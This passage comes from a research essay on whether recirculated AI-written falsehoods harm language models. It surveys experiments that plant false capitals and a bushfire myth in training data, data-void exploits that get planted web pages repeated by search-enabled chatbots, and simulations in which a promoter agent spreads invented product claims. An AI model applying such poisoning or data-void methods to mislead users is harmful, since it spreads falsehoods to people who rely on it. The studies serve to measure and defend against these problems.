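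The false chatbot answers about Claude Shannon and the fake studies of bixonimania both carried disclaimers, but these might not protect a model if enough of those pages entered its training corpus. A fact-check that argues against a claim throughout could work better than a disclaimer above a text that supports the claim, but this experiment did not test that.

### Wrong capitals in a guessing game

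Tian and Rizoiu examined decisions that depend on a false fact. They compared the eight models described earlier, which they had trained on wrong capitals, with the same models trained on matching text that gave the true capitals.

They then used the models in a game played on boards of eight cities, including the true capital and the planted one. The model never sees the whole board, but answers seven yes-or-no questions such as "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" A fixed rule then picks the city that best fits the answers, and it can tolerate one wrong answer. Any difference in which city is picked must therefore come from the model's answers.

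| Model | Planted capital chosen in direct tests | Planted capital chosen in the game, after true → false training | Game accuracy, after true → false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
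| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

False training raised the choice of the planted capital by only 1.7–14.4 percentage points. This partly supports the sceptic, because the falsehood dominated the direct answers but carried over to few of the decisions. One possible reason is that the direct tests closely resembled the training sentences, while the game's questions about the capitals took a different form. Accuracy fell by 3.3–26.4 points, more than those choices explain. The rule may pick a third city when some answers fit the true capital and others fit the planted one.

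The falsehoods sometimes affected a model's decisions even when it answered correctly if asked directly. With 500 false statements per country instead of 1,000, the two smallest models still favoured the true capital in some cases when asked directly. Those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the smallest model switched from the true capital to the planted one, and 12 of the 18 for the next smallest.

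Tian and Rizoiu then tried to repair a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After further training on text about other countries, the model answered 146 of 165 prompts with the planted city, up from 121. Training on the true statements restored the facts, but its effect on the game depended on how the false statements had entered the training text.

In one version of the experiment, false statements replaced all the true ones. After correction, the model preferred the true capital in 96.4–100% of direct comparisons, but its accuracy in the game was 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models given the same correction but never trained on false statements reached 88.4%.

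The experiment shows that a correction can damage a model's ability to use a fact. The old falsehood did not cause these poor decisions, since the corrected model picked the planted capital on only 25 of 825 boards. Its yes-or-no answers had also become almost uninformative. It answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was correct and to 49.0% of the others. Before the correction, its accuracy in the game was 81.1–93.5%.

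In the other version, the training data had included the true statements alongside the false ones, which is closer to what the web contains for a well-covered fact. Correction restored the preference for the true capital to 98.8%, while game accuracy fell from 88.8% to 82.7%. The preference was still much weaker than in models without the false training, with a median log-probability margin of about 5 instead of 13–17. Later training on false text might therefore reverse it more easily. Both correction experiments used one small model and three runs each.

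Correction may have another drawback. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that training a model on false answers that contradict what it already knows can cause misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with its developers' aims. True corrections of inherited falsehoods also contradict what the model has learned, but whether they cause the same harm is an open question.

### A story that outlasted its number

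Tian and Rizoiu also studied a real-world falsehood. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had made more than 180 arrests for arson. In fact, the police had taken legal action against 183 people over various fire offences and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

The researchers trained a Qwen model on the false posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, three times each. They asked each trained model 12 questions about the fires, ten of which did not mention arson. The models trained on the false posts produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Only seven of those 15 answers included the number 183, and the others had figures such as 13 or 133.

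A second experiment varied the number and the wording separately. When the training text used the phrase "arrests for arson" with the correct number, 24, 7 of the models' 12 answers still contained the claim about arson arrests. When the text referred to charges instead, none did, even with the wrong number, 183. Training a model on the correct number would therefore probably not remove the false story.

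This result covers one claim in one model, and the posts made up 1.76% of the training text, a large share for a single story. The false account was also easy to override. When the researchers put the correct legal categories into the prompt, none of the 12 answers from the models trained on the false posts claimed arrests, although three still gave a wrong number of charges.

### How much of the correction argument survives

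The correction argument holds up well as a claim about average accuracy. Post-training can counter popular misconceptions, and reasoning recovers many facts that a model has stored but would otherwise fail to recall. Suppose a model inherits 1,000 falsehoods, of which 900 are popular misconceptions and 100 concern obscure facts. If post-training removes 90% of the misconceptions and 10% of the obscure falsehoods, 180 remain, a drop of 82%. But obscure falsehoods now make up half of the total, up from a tenth.

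The argument is much weaker for a particular error, such as dating the bridge's opening to 1894. Post-training is likely to remove the error only if someone has found it or the model has also stored the correct date. Asking when the bridge opened would not be enough to test whether a correction had worked. A developer would also have to ask whether it opened in 1894 and ask questions that depend on the date, such as how old the bridge was in 1950.

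## Whether web search corrects falsehoods or brings them back

Sceptics also expect web search to correct falsehoods that remain after post-training. A chatbot that has learned 1894 as the bridge's opening date, or has learned no date, can look the bridge up before it answers. This works only if the search finds an accurate page and the chatbot relies on that page over any false ones.

### From question to answer

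The chatbot first turns the user's question into one or more search queries. It can try several wordings and languages, which helps it find corrections. Huo reports that Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, has seen chatbots find debunkings that existed only in Turkish. But the queries usually keep the user's key terms. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) imagine a parent who asks whether a supplement called "Ulvexa" is safe. If a seller made up the name, nearly every page that contains it will be the seller's own.

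A ranking system then picks the pages. BM25, a standard method, scores a page by how often it contains the words of the query and gives rare words more weight. Some systems have a language model reorder the results. Either way, the score mainly reflects relevance, so an article with the wrong date for a bridge ranks about as well as the same article with the right one. Search engines also tend to favour established sites, which helps on subjects those sites cover, but some of those sites block AI crawlers. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a February 2026 audit in which Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did. The BBC's restrictions on AI companies probably explain much of the difference.

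The audit put 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories to six chatbots. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always answered correctly. Most of the 1,497 wrong answers began with the search: in 38.8% of them the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough, and in 32.7% it had answered from a related page with different facts. For example, when asked what share of the world's merchant mariners were Indian, one chatbot answered 10% from an English-language industry site, while the BBC's Hindi article gave 7%. Since chatbots repeat accurate pages so reliably, they presumably repeat false ones too.

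The model also compares the pages with what it learned in training. This gives it good reason to doubt a page with a new date for a famous battle, but doesn't help with a page about an obscure bridge. *Beyond Belief* (2026) found that three small or older models rated credible news 2.1–2.4 points above archived false claims that fact-checkers had covered. For two of the models, the gap was 1.8 and 1.5 points smaller when the false claims were newly generated. The two sets of claims also differed in format and source, so novelty may not fully explain the smaller gap.

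Web search bypasses the filters that developers apply to training data. It is also much faster, since a new page can appear in a chatbot's answer as soon as a search engine has indexed it, while reaching users through training usually takes months. Guerra and colleagues published one page in each of 56 data voids, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about those subjects. The page turned up in 31% of answers overall, and in 42.3% when it was on an old site or on a new one they had manually indexed. An established local history site would be in the group with the higher rate. The chatbots attached a warning to only 26.8% of the planted content they used or cited.

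### Accuracy with and without search

Google's FACTS benchmark has separate parts for questions that models answer from memory and questions they answer with web search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* (2025) gives these scores from December 2025:

| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
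| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The two parts use different questions, so the differences only roughly measure the effect of search. Part of the gain also comes from answering more often. GPT-5 declined 13% of the memory questions and got about 31% wrong, compared with at most 22% wrong on the search questions. That is still an improvement, but smaller than the 22-point rise in its score.

The Stanford audit is better evidence that search supplies facts a model lacks, because no model could have learned that day's news in training. The three best chatbots answered 94–96% of the questions correctly. Average accuracy was 79.3% for Hindi and 88.9–91.3% for the other five regional services. When the researchers removed the answer options in a separate check, accuracy fell by 16–17%.

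Search can also turn a harmless refusal into a falsehood. In NewsGuard's audits of ten chatbots, the share of questions they declined fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, as they gained access to live web pages. Over the same year, the rate at which they repeated false claims rose to 35%, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. One fabricated news report claimed that a Moldovan politician had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Six chatbots repeated the claim as fact, and several linked to the Pravda network as their source, Euronews (2025) reported.

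### The NPR and NewsGuard test

NPR and NewsGuard found much better results in July 2026. They chose 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" They put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) and four search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex).

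Chatbots debunked false claims in about three quarters of 180 answers and failed to challenge them in 12, or 6.7%, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. An answer counted as a debunking if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately somewhere in the text and reached the right conclusion, and as a complete failure if it did none of these. The remaining answers, roughly 33, were muddled. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and added a note of doubt only in the sixth paragraph.

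The search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages, or 15%. NPR counted a page as a failure only if all its relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically. This standard is lenient because a user could still click on a false link next to a true one. But one of the four search engines was Russian, which may have raised the failure rate for Russian propaganda. The test also covered only 15 stories, so the chatbots' advantage over the search engines could shrink in a larger test.

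AI summaries above search results debunked most of the claims but failed more often than ordinary links did. NPR collected 62 of these summaries. Most of Google's got the stories right, most of Bing's failed, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. After NPR shared the failures with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing summaries for those queries. That protects users from these 15 stories, but this kind of fix depends on someone reporting the error.

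All the chatbots in this test could search, so the test cannot separate the effect of search from that of training. Sources seem to have made some answers worse and others better. Claude's answers cited state-aligned sites more often when they failed than when they succeeded. Research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, which Abu-Fadel also describes, found that models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the rest. Fact-checkers may choose stories that are easier to refute, but the gap is what one would expect if their articles help.

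The Stanford audit shows how much worse chatbots can do when nobody has debunked the error in a question. The researchers changed one detail, such as who had said something, in each of a set of US and Canadian news questions. The accuracy of four leading models fell from 88–96% to between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4). Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but gave the right final answer only 55% of the time.

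### What Full Fact found

From February 2026, Full Fact put its reporters' questions to three Gemini models, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 just before publishing a fact check, and again afterwards. It listed 39 major errors in the first five months but did not publish the number of questions, so readers cannot calculate an error rate to compare with NPR's 6.7%.

| | NPR and NewsGuard | Full Fact |
|---|---|---|
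| Questions | 30, half of them leading | Neutral, total not published |
| Models | Six consumer chatbots | Five models through developer interfaces |
| Timing | Up to seven months after a story first appeared | Just before and after a fact check |
| Subject | State propaganda narratives | Mostly images and video |
| Result | 12 complete failures in 180 answers | 39 listed errors |

Timing explains part of the contrast. Full Fact asked its first round of questions before it had published its own article, when a search would probably have found little. The subject matters even more, because at least 32 of the 39 entries concern pictures or video, such as an AI-generated image of a Ryanair cabin window that several models called real. Text search is a poor way to identify a picture, particularly since, according to OpenAI, the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images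 themselves. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated Gemini models and said its consumer website consistently debunked the same claims.

Full Fact's list is also more favourable to the correction argument than it looks from the total. Thirty-three entries describe errors made before a fact check appeared. Six describe errors made afterwards, and five of those were earlier errors that had persisted. If Full Fact repeated every question, the original error survived for only five of the 33 claims. Several corrected answers cited Full Fact's articles, so retrieval helped in some cases.

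Other corrections may just reflect answers that vary from day to day. Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, after the fact check, but then said that Mamdani was not the mayor. Full Fact's later project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, asked leading models the same 22 questions daily for ten weeks. No model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions, although some presented outdated rules or figures as current.

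In one of the 39 errors, retrieval directly brought back falsehoods. A Gemini model correctly answered that there were no reports of Prince William challenging the mayor of London. It then falsely added that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs, with links to fake news articles as evidence.

### When AI pages fill the search results

People had made up or spread most of the falsehoods in these tests. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested what happens as AI-written pages join the pool that a search draws on. They took 1,000 questions with known answers and collected ten web pages for each. In each of 20 rounds they added one AI-written page per question, so the AI share of the pool rose from zero to two thirds. They ran the experiment with two rankers, BM25 and a language model.

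In one scenario, a small OpenAI model, GPT-5-nano, combined some of the original pages into well-written articles with keywords to help them rank in search results. In the other, it wrote pages without using the originals and then replaced names and numbers with plausible but wrong ones. Another model judged 67% of the well-written pages, 52% of the original pages and 38% of the misleading pages to be correct.

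| After 20 rounds | AI share of the top ten results | AI share of citations | Answer accuracy, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-written pages, BM25 | 81.0% | 87.0% | 68.2% → 67.7% |
| Well-written pages, model ranker | 80.0% | 81.7% | 68.4% → 70.2% |
| Misleading pages, BM25 | 19.0% | 0.5% | 68.2% → 65.6% |
| Misleading pages, model ranker | 0.1% | 0.0% | 68.4% → 67.9% |

The well-written pages came to dominate the search results without making the answers less accurate, which fits the sceptic's view that AI text need not lower accuracy. Even when they made up a third of the pool, somewhat above the measured AI share of web pages, they filled 43–45% of the top ten results. The misleading pages did little to lower accuracy because the answering model rarely cited them. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points with BM25, though this may be mostly noise. With the model ranker, it was 1.8 points lower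 after five rounds, although almost no misleading pages had reached the top ten by then.

However, the misleading pages may have ranked badly for reasons unrelated to their errors. GPT-5-nano wrote them without the original pages or keywords from those pages, so they were probably less relevant to the questions. A recirculated falsehood often appears on a page that is otherwise accurate and well written. The article with the wrong bridge date would resemble the well-written pages, which the rankers favoured. Yu, Kim and Kim did not test pages that were good except for one shared error. Every question also started with ten ordinary web pages that competed with the AI text.

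### False claims on a shared web

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed that competition in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*. They wrote 540 false claims about things that do not exist, such as a Xiaomi wristband called the Smart Band Rowan. Their simulated web had background pages on related subjects, but none mentioned the invented things, so the claims began in a data void.

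Each simulation had six AI agents and ran for ten rounds. One agent had instructions to promote the claim, and the other five judged it for themselves. In every round, each agent searched the web with the claim as its query, read three results and its neighbours' messages, updated its private notes, and accepted the claim, rejected it or remained uncertain. The promoter published an article each round, and so did any other agent that accepted the claim. Other agents could then find those articles in their own searches, which creates the feedback loop that worries the sceptics' opponents.

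The models accepted 0–9.1% of the claims when asked about them without any of this material. By the last round, acceptance among the five agents had reached 96.0% in the worst case, which used Qwen3-32B. Average acceptance across three ways of connecting the agents was 94.5% for Qwen3-32B, 50.4% for GPT-5.5, 39.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 35.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.

Web search caused most of the errors. Agents running on the small model Qwen3-8B accepted 85.0% of the claims when search was their only source of information. Without search, they accepted 6.6–29.8%, depending on whether they could exchange messages and keep notes. In a separate one-step test, the acceptance rate was 88.1% when only one of ten search results was a false page.

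But recirculation added very little. When only the promoter could publish, the agents running on Qwen3-8B still accepted 83.1% of the claims, compared with 84.4% when they could also publish articles supporting claims they had accepted. The first false pages had already convinced them. Copies may matter more for cautious models. In one simulation with GPT-5.5, an agent stayed uncertain about the Rowan wristband after reading the promoter's article, because the other results were about different products. In the next round, its three search results were all articles by the promoter or other agents, and a neighbour had also accepted the claim. The agent then accepted it and published its own article. This is a small example of Hu's synthetic consensus, in which repetition takes the place of independent evidence.

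When the promoter stopped after round 4, acceptance barely changed, since its articles remained on the web. The researchers then tested several remedies with Qwen3-8B:

| Remedy | Claims accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Labels marking the background pages as official sources | 83.4% |
| Reminder to judge independently | 79.7% |
| One article refuting the claim | 57.1% |
| Notice to every agent that the claim is false | 27.8% |

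The labels probably failed because the official pages did not address the claim. The single refutation did fairly well against as many as 30 supporting articles. It addressed the exact claim that agents searched for, which would have helped it reach the top three results. The notice worked best, but it requires a platform that already knows the claim is false and can reach everyone who might believe it.

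These acceptance rates do not apply to the web as a whole, where most questions have some accurate coverage. They are more relevant to invented products and diseases. Yu, Wang and colleagues cite a March 2026 case from China in which paid services posted many articles online about a smart wristband that did not exist, and several AI assistants recommended it.

### When search reduces errors

A simple calculation shows when search is a net correction. Let *e* be the chance that a model gives a wrong answer without searching, *h* the chance that it bases its answer on a page it finds, and *f* the chance that this page is wrong on the point in question. If it otherwise answers as before, its error rate with search is

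(1 − *h*) × *e* + *h* × *f*

This is lower than *e* whenever *f* is lower than *e*, so search can help even when most pages about a fact are wrong. Five of the eight pages about the bridge's engineer give the wrong name, so *f* is 62.5% if the model relies on one of them at random. A model that always guesses, and is wrong 75% of the time, would be wrong 65% of the time if it relied on a page in 80% of cases. A model that usually declines to answer, and gives a wrong name only 10% of the time, would give one 52% of the time if it relied on pages equally often. It would also give the right name at least 30% of the time, but a user with no other source could not tell which answers were right.

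Search tends to reduce errors about recent, widely reported news, because *e* is high for anything that happened after training and *f* is low when many edited publications cover the event. It also tends to help with popular falsehoods once a fact-checker has published an article that uses the same terms as the false story. Search is most likely to add errors when the question contains a name or detail that only false pages use. ChatGPT's use of Grokipedia on obscure subjects also suggests this.

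The bridge's opening date remains the riskiest case for search while the only page says 1894, but search also makes the error easier to fix. If the history site's owner changes the date to 1911, chatbots that search can answer correctly once the search engine reindexes the page, but a model that learned 1894 in training may keep that date until its developer trains a new one.

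## What rising accuracy scores show

The accuracy argument is that models' scores on factual tests rose while AI text grew from almost nothing to about a quarter of web pages, which suggests that recirculated falsehoods did no serious damage.

Accuracy scores rose steeply, but models improved in several other ways at the same time, and those improvements could have outweighed any loss from recirculated falsehoods. A better argument that recirculation is a minor problem is that models make up many errors without any false source.

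### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience is a test of difficult factual questions from Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models. At launch it had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software engineering, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Models answer in their own words without web search, so the test measures their stored knowledge. The company argues that this knowledge matters even for models that can search, because they need it to search for the right things.

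A separate AI model compares each response with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains. Three measures follow from these marks:

accuracy = correct answers / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect answers / all responses that were not correct

net score = percentage correct − percentage incorrect

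The hallucination rate is the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer, not the share of all its answers that were wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score at the launch, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%, so it answered about 31% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate was just under 50% because those wrong answers were about half of the 64% it did not get right.

A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge either. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the board was 1%, which Artificial Analysis reported for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. It presumably declined nearly every question it could not answer.

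The net score discourages guessing, which most tests encourage. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores best by guessing, however unsure it is. They propose deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only if the model's chance of being right is above *t*. AA-Omniscience deducts one point, which sets the threshold at 50%.

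### The trend since November 2025

The table shows the most accurate model at five dates, with the share of all questions it answered wrongly.

| Date | Most accurate model | Accuracy | Net score | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 (launch) | Grok 4 | 39% | Just above 0 | About 39% |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 16 | 40% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 37% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 24% |
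| November 2026 (version 1.1) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 46 | 22% |

The last column is the accuracy minus the net score. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 22% of all questions wrongly (68 − 46), and the remaining 10% were partly correct or not attempted. Grok 4's figure is 64% of the 61% of questions it did not get right. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that 64% as its hallucination rate.

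The last row is not strictly comparable with the others because it comes from a new version of the test. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, this version has 3,000 questions, some of them new, and leaves out older ones that had become too easy to distinguish between models. Most models scored lower as a result. But Fable 5.1 also scored 67.2% on the original test, so the best accuracy on version 1 rose from 39% to 67% in about ten months.

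Leaked test questions explain little of the rise in accuracy. The company had published 600 of the original 6,000 questions, and a model with 39% accuracy could have gained only about six points by memorising all of them. Version 1.1 dropped those 600 questions, and Fable 5.1's accuracy did not fall.

The November figures date from the start of the month, before the release of newer models such as Gemini 4 Neon.

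A more accurate model can also give more wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that accuracy rose from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 67.2% for Fable 5.1, but the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. The newer model attempted more questions, so the share of all questions answered wrongly also rose, from 22.0% to 23.8%, cancelling the gain in correct answers.

By contrast, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score in November 2026, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. It answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1 but gave less than a quarter as many false answers.

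### An upper limit on inherited errors

The low hallucination rates are this benchmark's best evidence for the sceptic. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 4%, so whatever its accuracy, it answered at most 4% of the questions wrongly, and only some of those errors were inherited. An error rate that low would be hard to achieve if recirculated falsehoods had spread widely through the subjects the test covers.

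However, a falsehood can do harm without producing a wrong answer. In the example of the bridge's engineer, five false pages and three correct ones led a cautious model to decline to answer. AA-Omniscience would record the question as not attempted, although the model might have answered correctly without the false pages.

The limit also applies only to the kind of question the test contains. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, an AI agent generated the questions from authoritative academic and industry sources, and they were meant to be precise and unambiguous. The questions are difficult, but each has an answer in a good source. The test probably doesn't include questions on which sources disagree, or questions answered only in an amateur's article, such as when a small-town bridge opened.

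The results are broken down by subject, not by how many sources state each fact. Accuracy on the rarest facts could therefore fall while overall accuracy rises.

The test would also miss any falsehood that had already reached the authoritative sources. The reference answer would then be wrong, and a model that had learned the same error would earn a point for repeating it. Hu warns about this, though nothing suggests that it is common in this benchmark.

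### Why the trend does not isolate recirculation

AA-Omniscience began too late to cover the growth of AI text from almost nothing. At the growth rate given earlier, the share of web pages with AI text rose by only about seven points between November 2025 and September 2026, while the best accuracy score rose by 28 points.

The models at the top of the table also come from four companies that use different training data and methods, and they differ in size. Artificial Analysis found at the launch that larger models tended to be more accurate, and suggested that Grok 4's size, which Elon Musk had put at three trillion parameters, might explain its lead. Larger models learn rarer falsehoods as well as rarer facts, so growth in model size could raise both accuracy and the number of inherited errors.

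Developers also improved their data and post-training over the same period. Better filtering and more careful use of trusted sources may have raised accuracy, while training models to decline when unsure reduced wrong answers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% in late 2025, according to The Decoder, compared with 4% for Gemini 4 Argon about a year later. For a model that answers 56% of questions correctly, that change would cut wrong answers from 39% of all questions to less than 2%, even if the model had gained no new knowledge and retained every falsehood it had learned.

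The observed rise is the sum of all these effects:

change in accuracy = gains from other improvements − loss from recirculation

A 28-point rise in accuracy could come from a gain of 28 points and no loss, or from a gain of 31 points and a loss of three.

Differences between models of the same period could easily hide a small loss of accuracy. Hacks/Hackers reported that three leading models' scores on Google's FACTS test without search spanned more than 45 points, although their developers could draw on much the same public web. The choice of questions also adds some noise. With 3,000 questions, an accuracy of 68% has a margin of error of about 1.7 points, so a single score could not reveal a one-point loss.

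The trend lacks a comparison between two versions of the same model, one trained on the usual text and the other on that text with the AI text removed. The two versions would have to match in size and post-training, so that a better model or more frequent abstention could not explain any difference in accuracy. Without such a comparison, the rising scores show only that recirculation has not cancelled the other improvements. That counts against predictions that AI text would soon make new models less accurate overall, but recirculation could still be lowering scores by several points.

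### Why most errors are probably fresh

The sceptic's better argument is that models invent so many wrong answers that recirculated ones may be a small part of the total. This argument doesn't depend on accuracy scores rising.

Adam Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different wrong title for Kalai's dissertation. A model that had copied a false date from a web page would have been more likely to give the same date each time.

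As described at the start, pretraining leads to such errors even when all the training text is true. The proof rests on a comparison between writing true statements and recognising them. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test if statements to which it gives a probability above some cut-off count as true. Kalai and colleagues proved that

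error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in recognising − small corrections

Suppose a model has no information about a fifth of the facts and cannot work them out. It can only guess when classifying statements about those facts, so it gets half of them wrong. If it classifies all other statements correctly, its overall error rate is 10% in classifying statements and must be at least about 20% in writing them.

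Facts that appear only once in the training text help to estimate how many facts are missing from it. Suppose the text states people's birthdays 1,000 times. It gives the birthdays of 100 famous people eight times each and those of 200 other people once each.

If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that it was the only one about that person. A new statement from the same kind of text would also have about a 20% chance of being about someone whose birthday was not in the model's training data. The idea comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed.

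Text about birthdays usually includes a date, so a calibrated model also gives one, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If users ask about people as often as their birthdays appear in the text, the model will be wrong about 20% of the time, even though its training text contains no false birthdays.

The formal guarantee requires far more than 1,000 statements. One of the corrections is (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training statements. This is almost 12 percentage points for a million statements but only about 0.5 points for a billion. The correction for the limited number of possible dates is another 0.5 points. With a billion statements, 20% of them appearing once, a perfectly calibrated model would therefore have an error rate of at least about 19%.

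In the example, the errors concern people whose birthdays are missing. The 200 birthdays seen once only indicate how many are missing, and a model with enough capacity could remember all 200 correctly. The theorem therefore does not mean that models get a fact wrong because it appeared only once. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which contains an earlier form of the result, found no statistical reason for pretraining to produce errors about facts that tend to appear more than once. The theorem thus explains little about errors on facts with three or eight sources, where false pages can outnumber correct ones.

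Fresh errors can also have causes other than missing facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 in ten separate trials how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three each time. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 got the correct answer, one, by spelling the word out.

The lower limit on errors applies only to models that have only been pretrained. Post-training can push a model below it by training the model to decline to answer, but this makes the model less well calibrated. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) describes this as a tension, because perfect calibration on rare facts could force a model to give some probability to statements it has never seen, including false ones. A model that stayed closer to its training text would make fewer new errors, but it would presumably also repeat the falsehoods in that text more faithfully.

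### How inherited errors can grow while scores improve

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much recirculated falsehoods might add to these fresh errors. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions, 600 about facts with many sources in the training text, 200 about facts with one source, and 200 about facts with none. Suppose also that in 5% of the one-source cases the source contains a recirculated falsehood, and that correct text outweighs any falsehoods about the facts with many sources.

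The smaller model in the table has learned half of the single-source facts, and the larger model has learned all of them. Both always answer. The third model is the same as the larger one, except that it has been post-trained to decline 90% of the questions it has no information about.

| | Correct | Declined | Fresh errors | Inherited errors | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 695 | 0 | 300 | 5 | 39 |
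| Larger model | 790 | 0 | 200 | 10 | 58 |
| Larger model that often declines | 790 | 180 | 20 | 10 | 76 |

For the two models that always answer, the sceptic is right that inherited errors add only modestly to the total. They make up less than 2% of the smaller model's errors and less than 5% of the larger model's. Removing every recirculated falsehood would raise the larger model's accuracy only from 79% to 80%.

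Accuracy and the net score both rose from the smaller model to the larger one, but inherited errors doubled. In the third model, one in three errors was inherited, because declining to answer removed most of the fresh errors and none of the inherited ones. On the 200 questions about facts with one source, all of the larger model's errors were inherited.

These proportions depend heavily on the invented 5%. If only one in 1,000 of the single sources contained a recirculated falsehood, the larger model would inherit, on average, 0.2 errors instead of ten, and the problem would be small even for rare facts. Neither the theorem nor AA-Omniscience provides the real figure, because the theorem assumes error-free text and AA-Omniscience takes its questions from authoritative sources.

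## Studies that would decide the question

Most of the evidence on recirculation comes from related problems, such as model collapse, deliberate poisoning and human propaganda. Five kinds of study could test it more directly.

### Training with and without AI text

The most direct test is to train two models that differ only in whether their training text includes AI-written web pages. Researchers would use a detector to flag AI-written pages in a recent corpus, then train the first model on the whole corpus. For the second model, they would replace each flagged page with an unflagged one of similar length, date and subject, because deleting the flagged pages would also remove correct facts, especially about recent events.

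Both models would then answer the same questions, grouped by how many training documents state the correct answer. If the sceptics are right, the two models will have nearly equal error rates within each group. If the first model made more errors on facts that few documents state, that would be evidence against their view, particularly if its extra wrong answers repeated statements from the flagged pages.

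Equal error rates on those facts would support the sceptics only if the models are large enough to learn rare facts, because a model that learns nothing from a single page cannot learn an error from one. Researchers should therefore first check that both models know some true facts that are just as thinly documented.

Developers also add AI text to training data on purpose. This text can contain errors too, so it would have to be the same for both models. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) used a language model to check 10,000 documents from each of several sources and found more factual errors in the synthetic documents than in the real ones.

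FineWeb is a convenient starting point because its developers released the corpus, the processing code and their test models, according to *The FineWeb Datasets*. The cost can be estimated from the snapshot tests in Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, for which the team trained 192 models with 1.8 billion parameters on 27 billion tokens each. This took over 60,000 hours on H100 chips, or about 310 hours per model. Computing needs grow roughly with parameters times tokens, so a model with 7 billion parameters and a trillion tokens would take about 45,000 hours. Training four copies of each version, eight models in all, would cost about $900,000 at an assumed $2.50 an hour.

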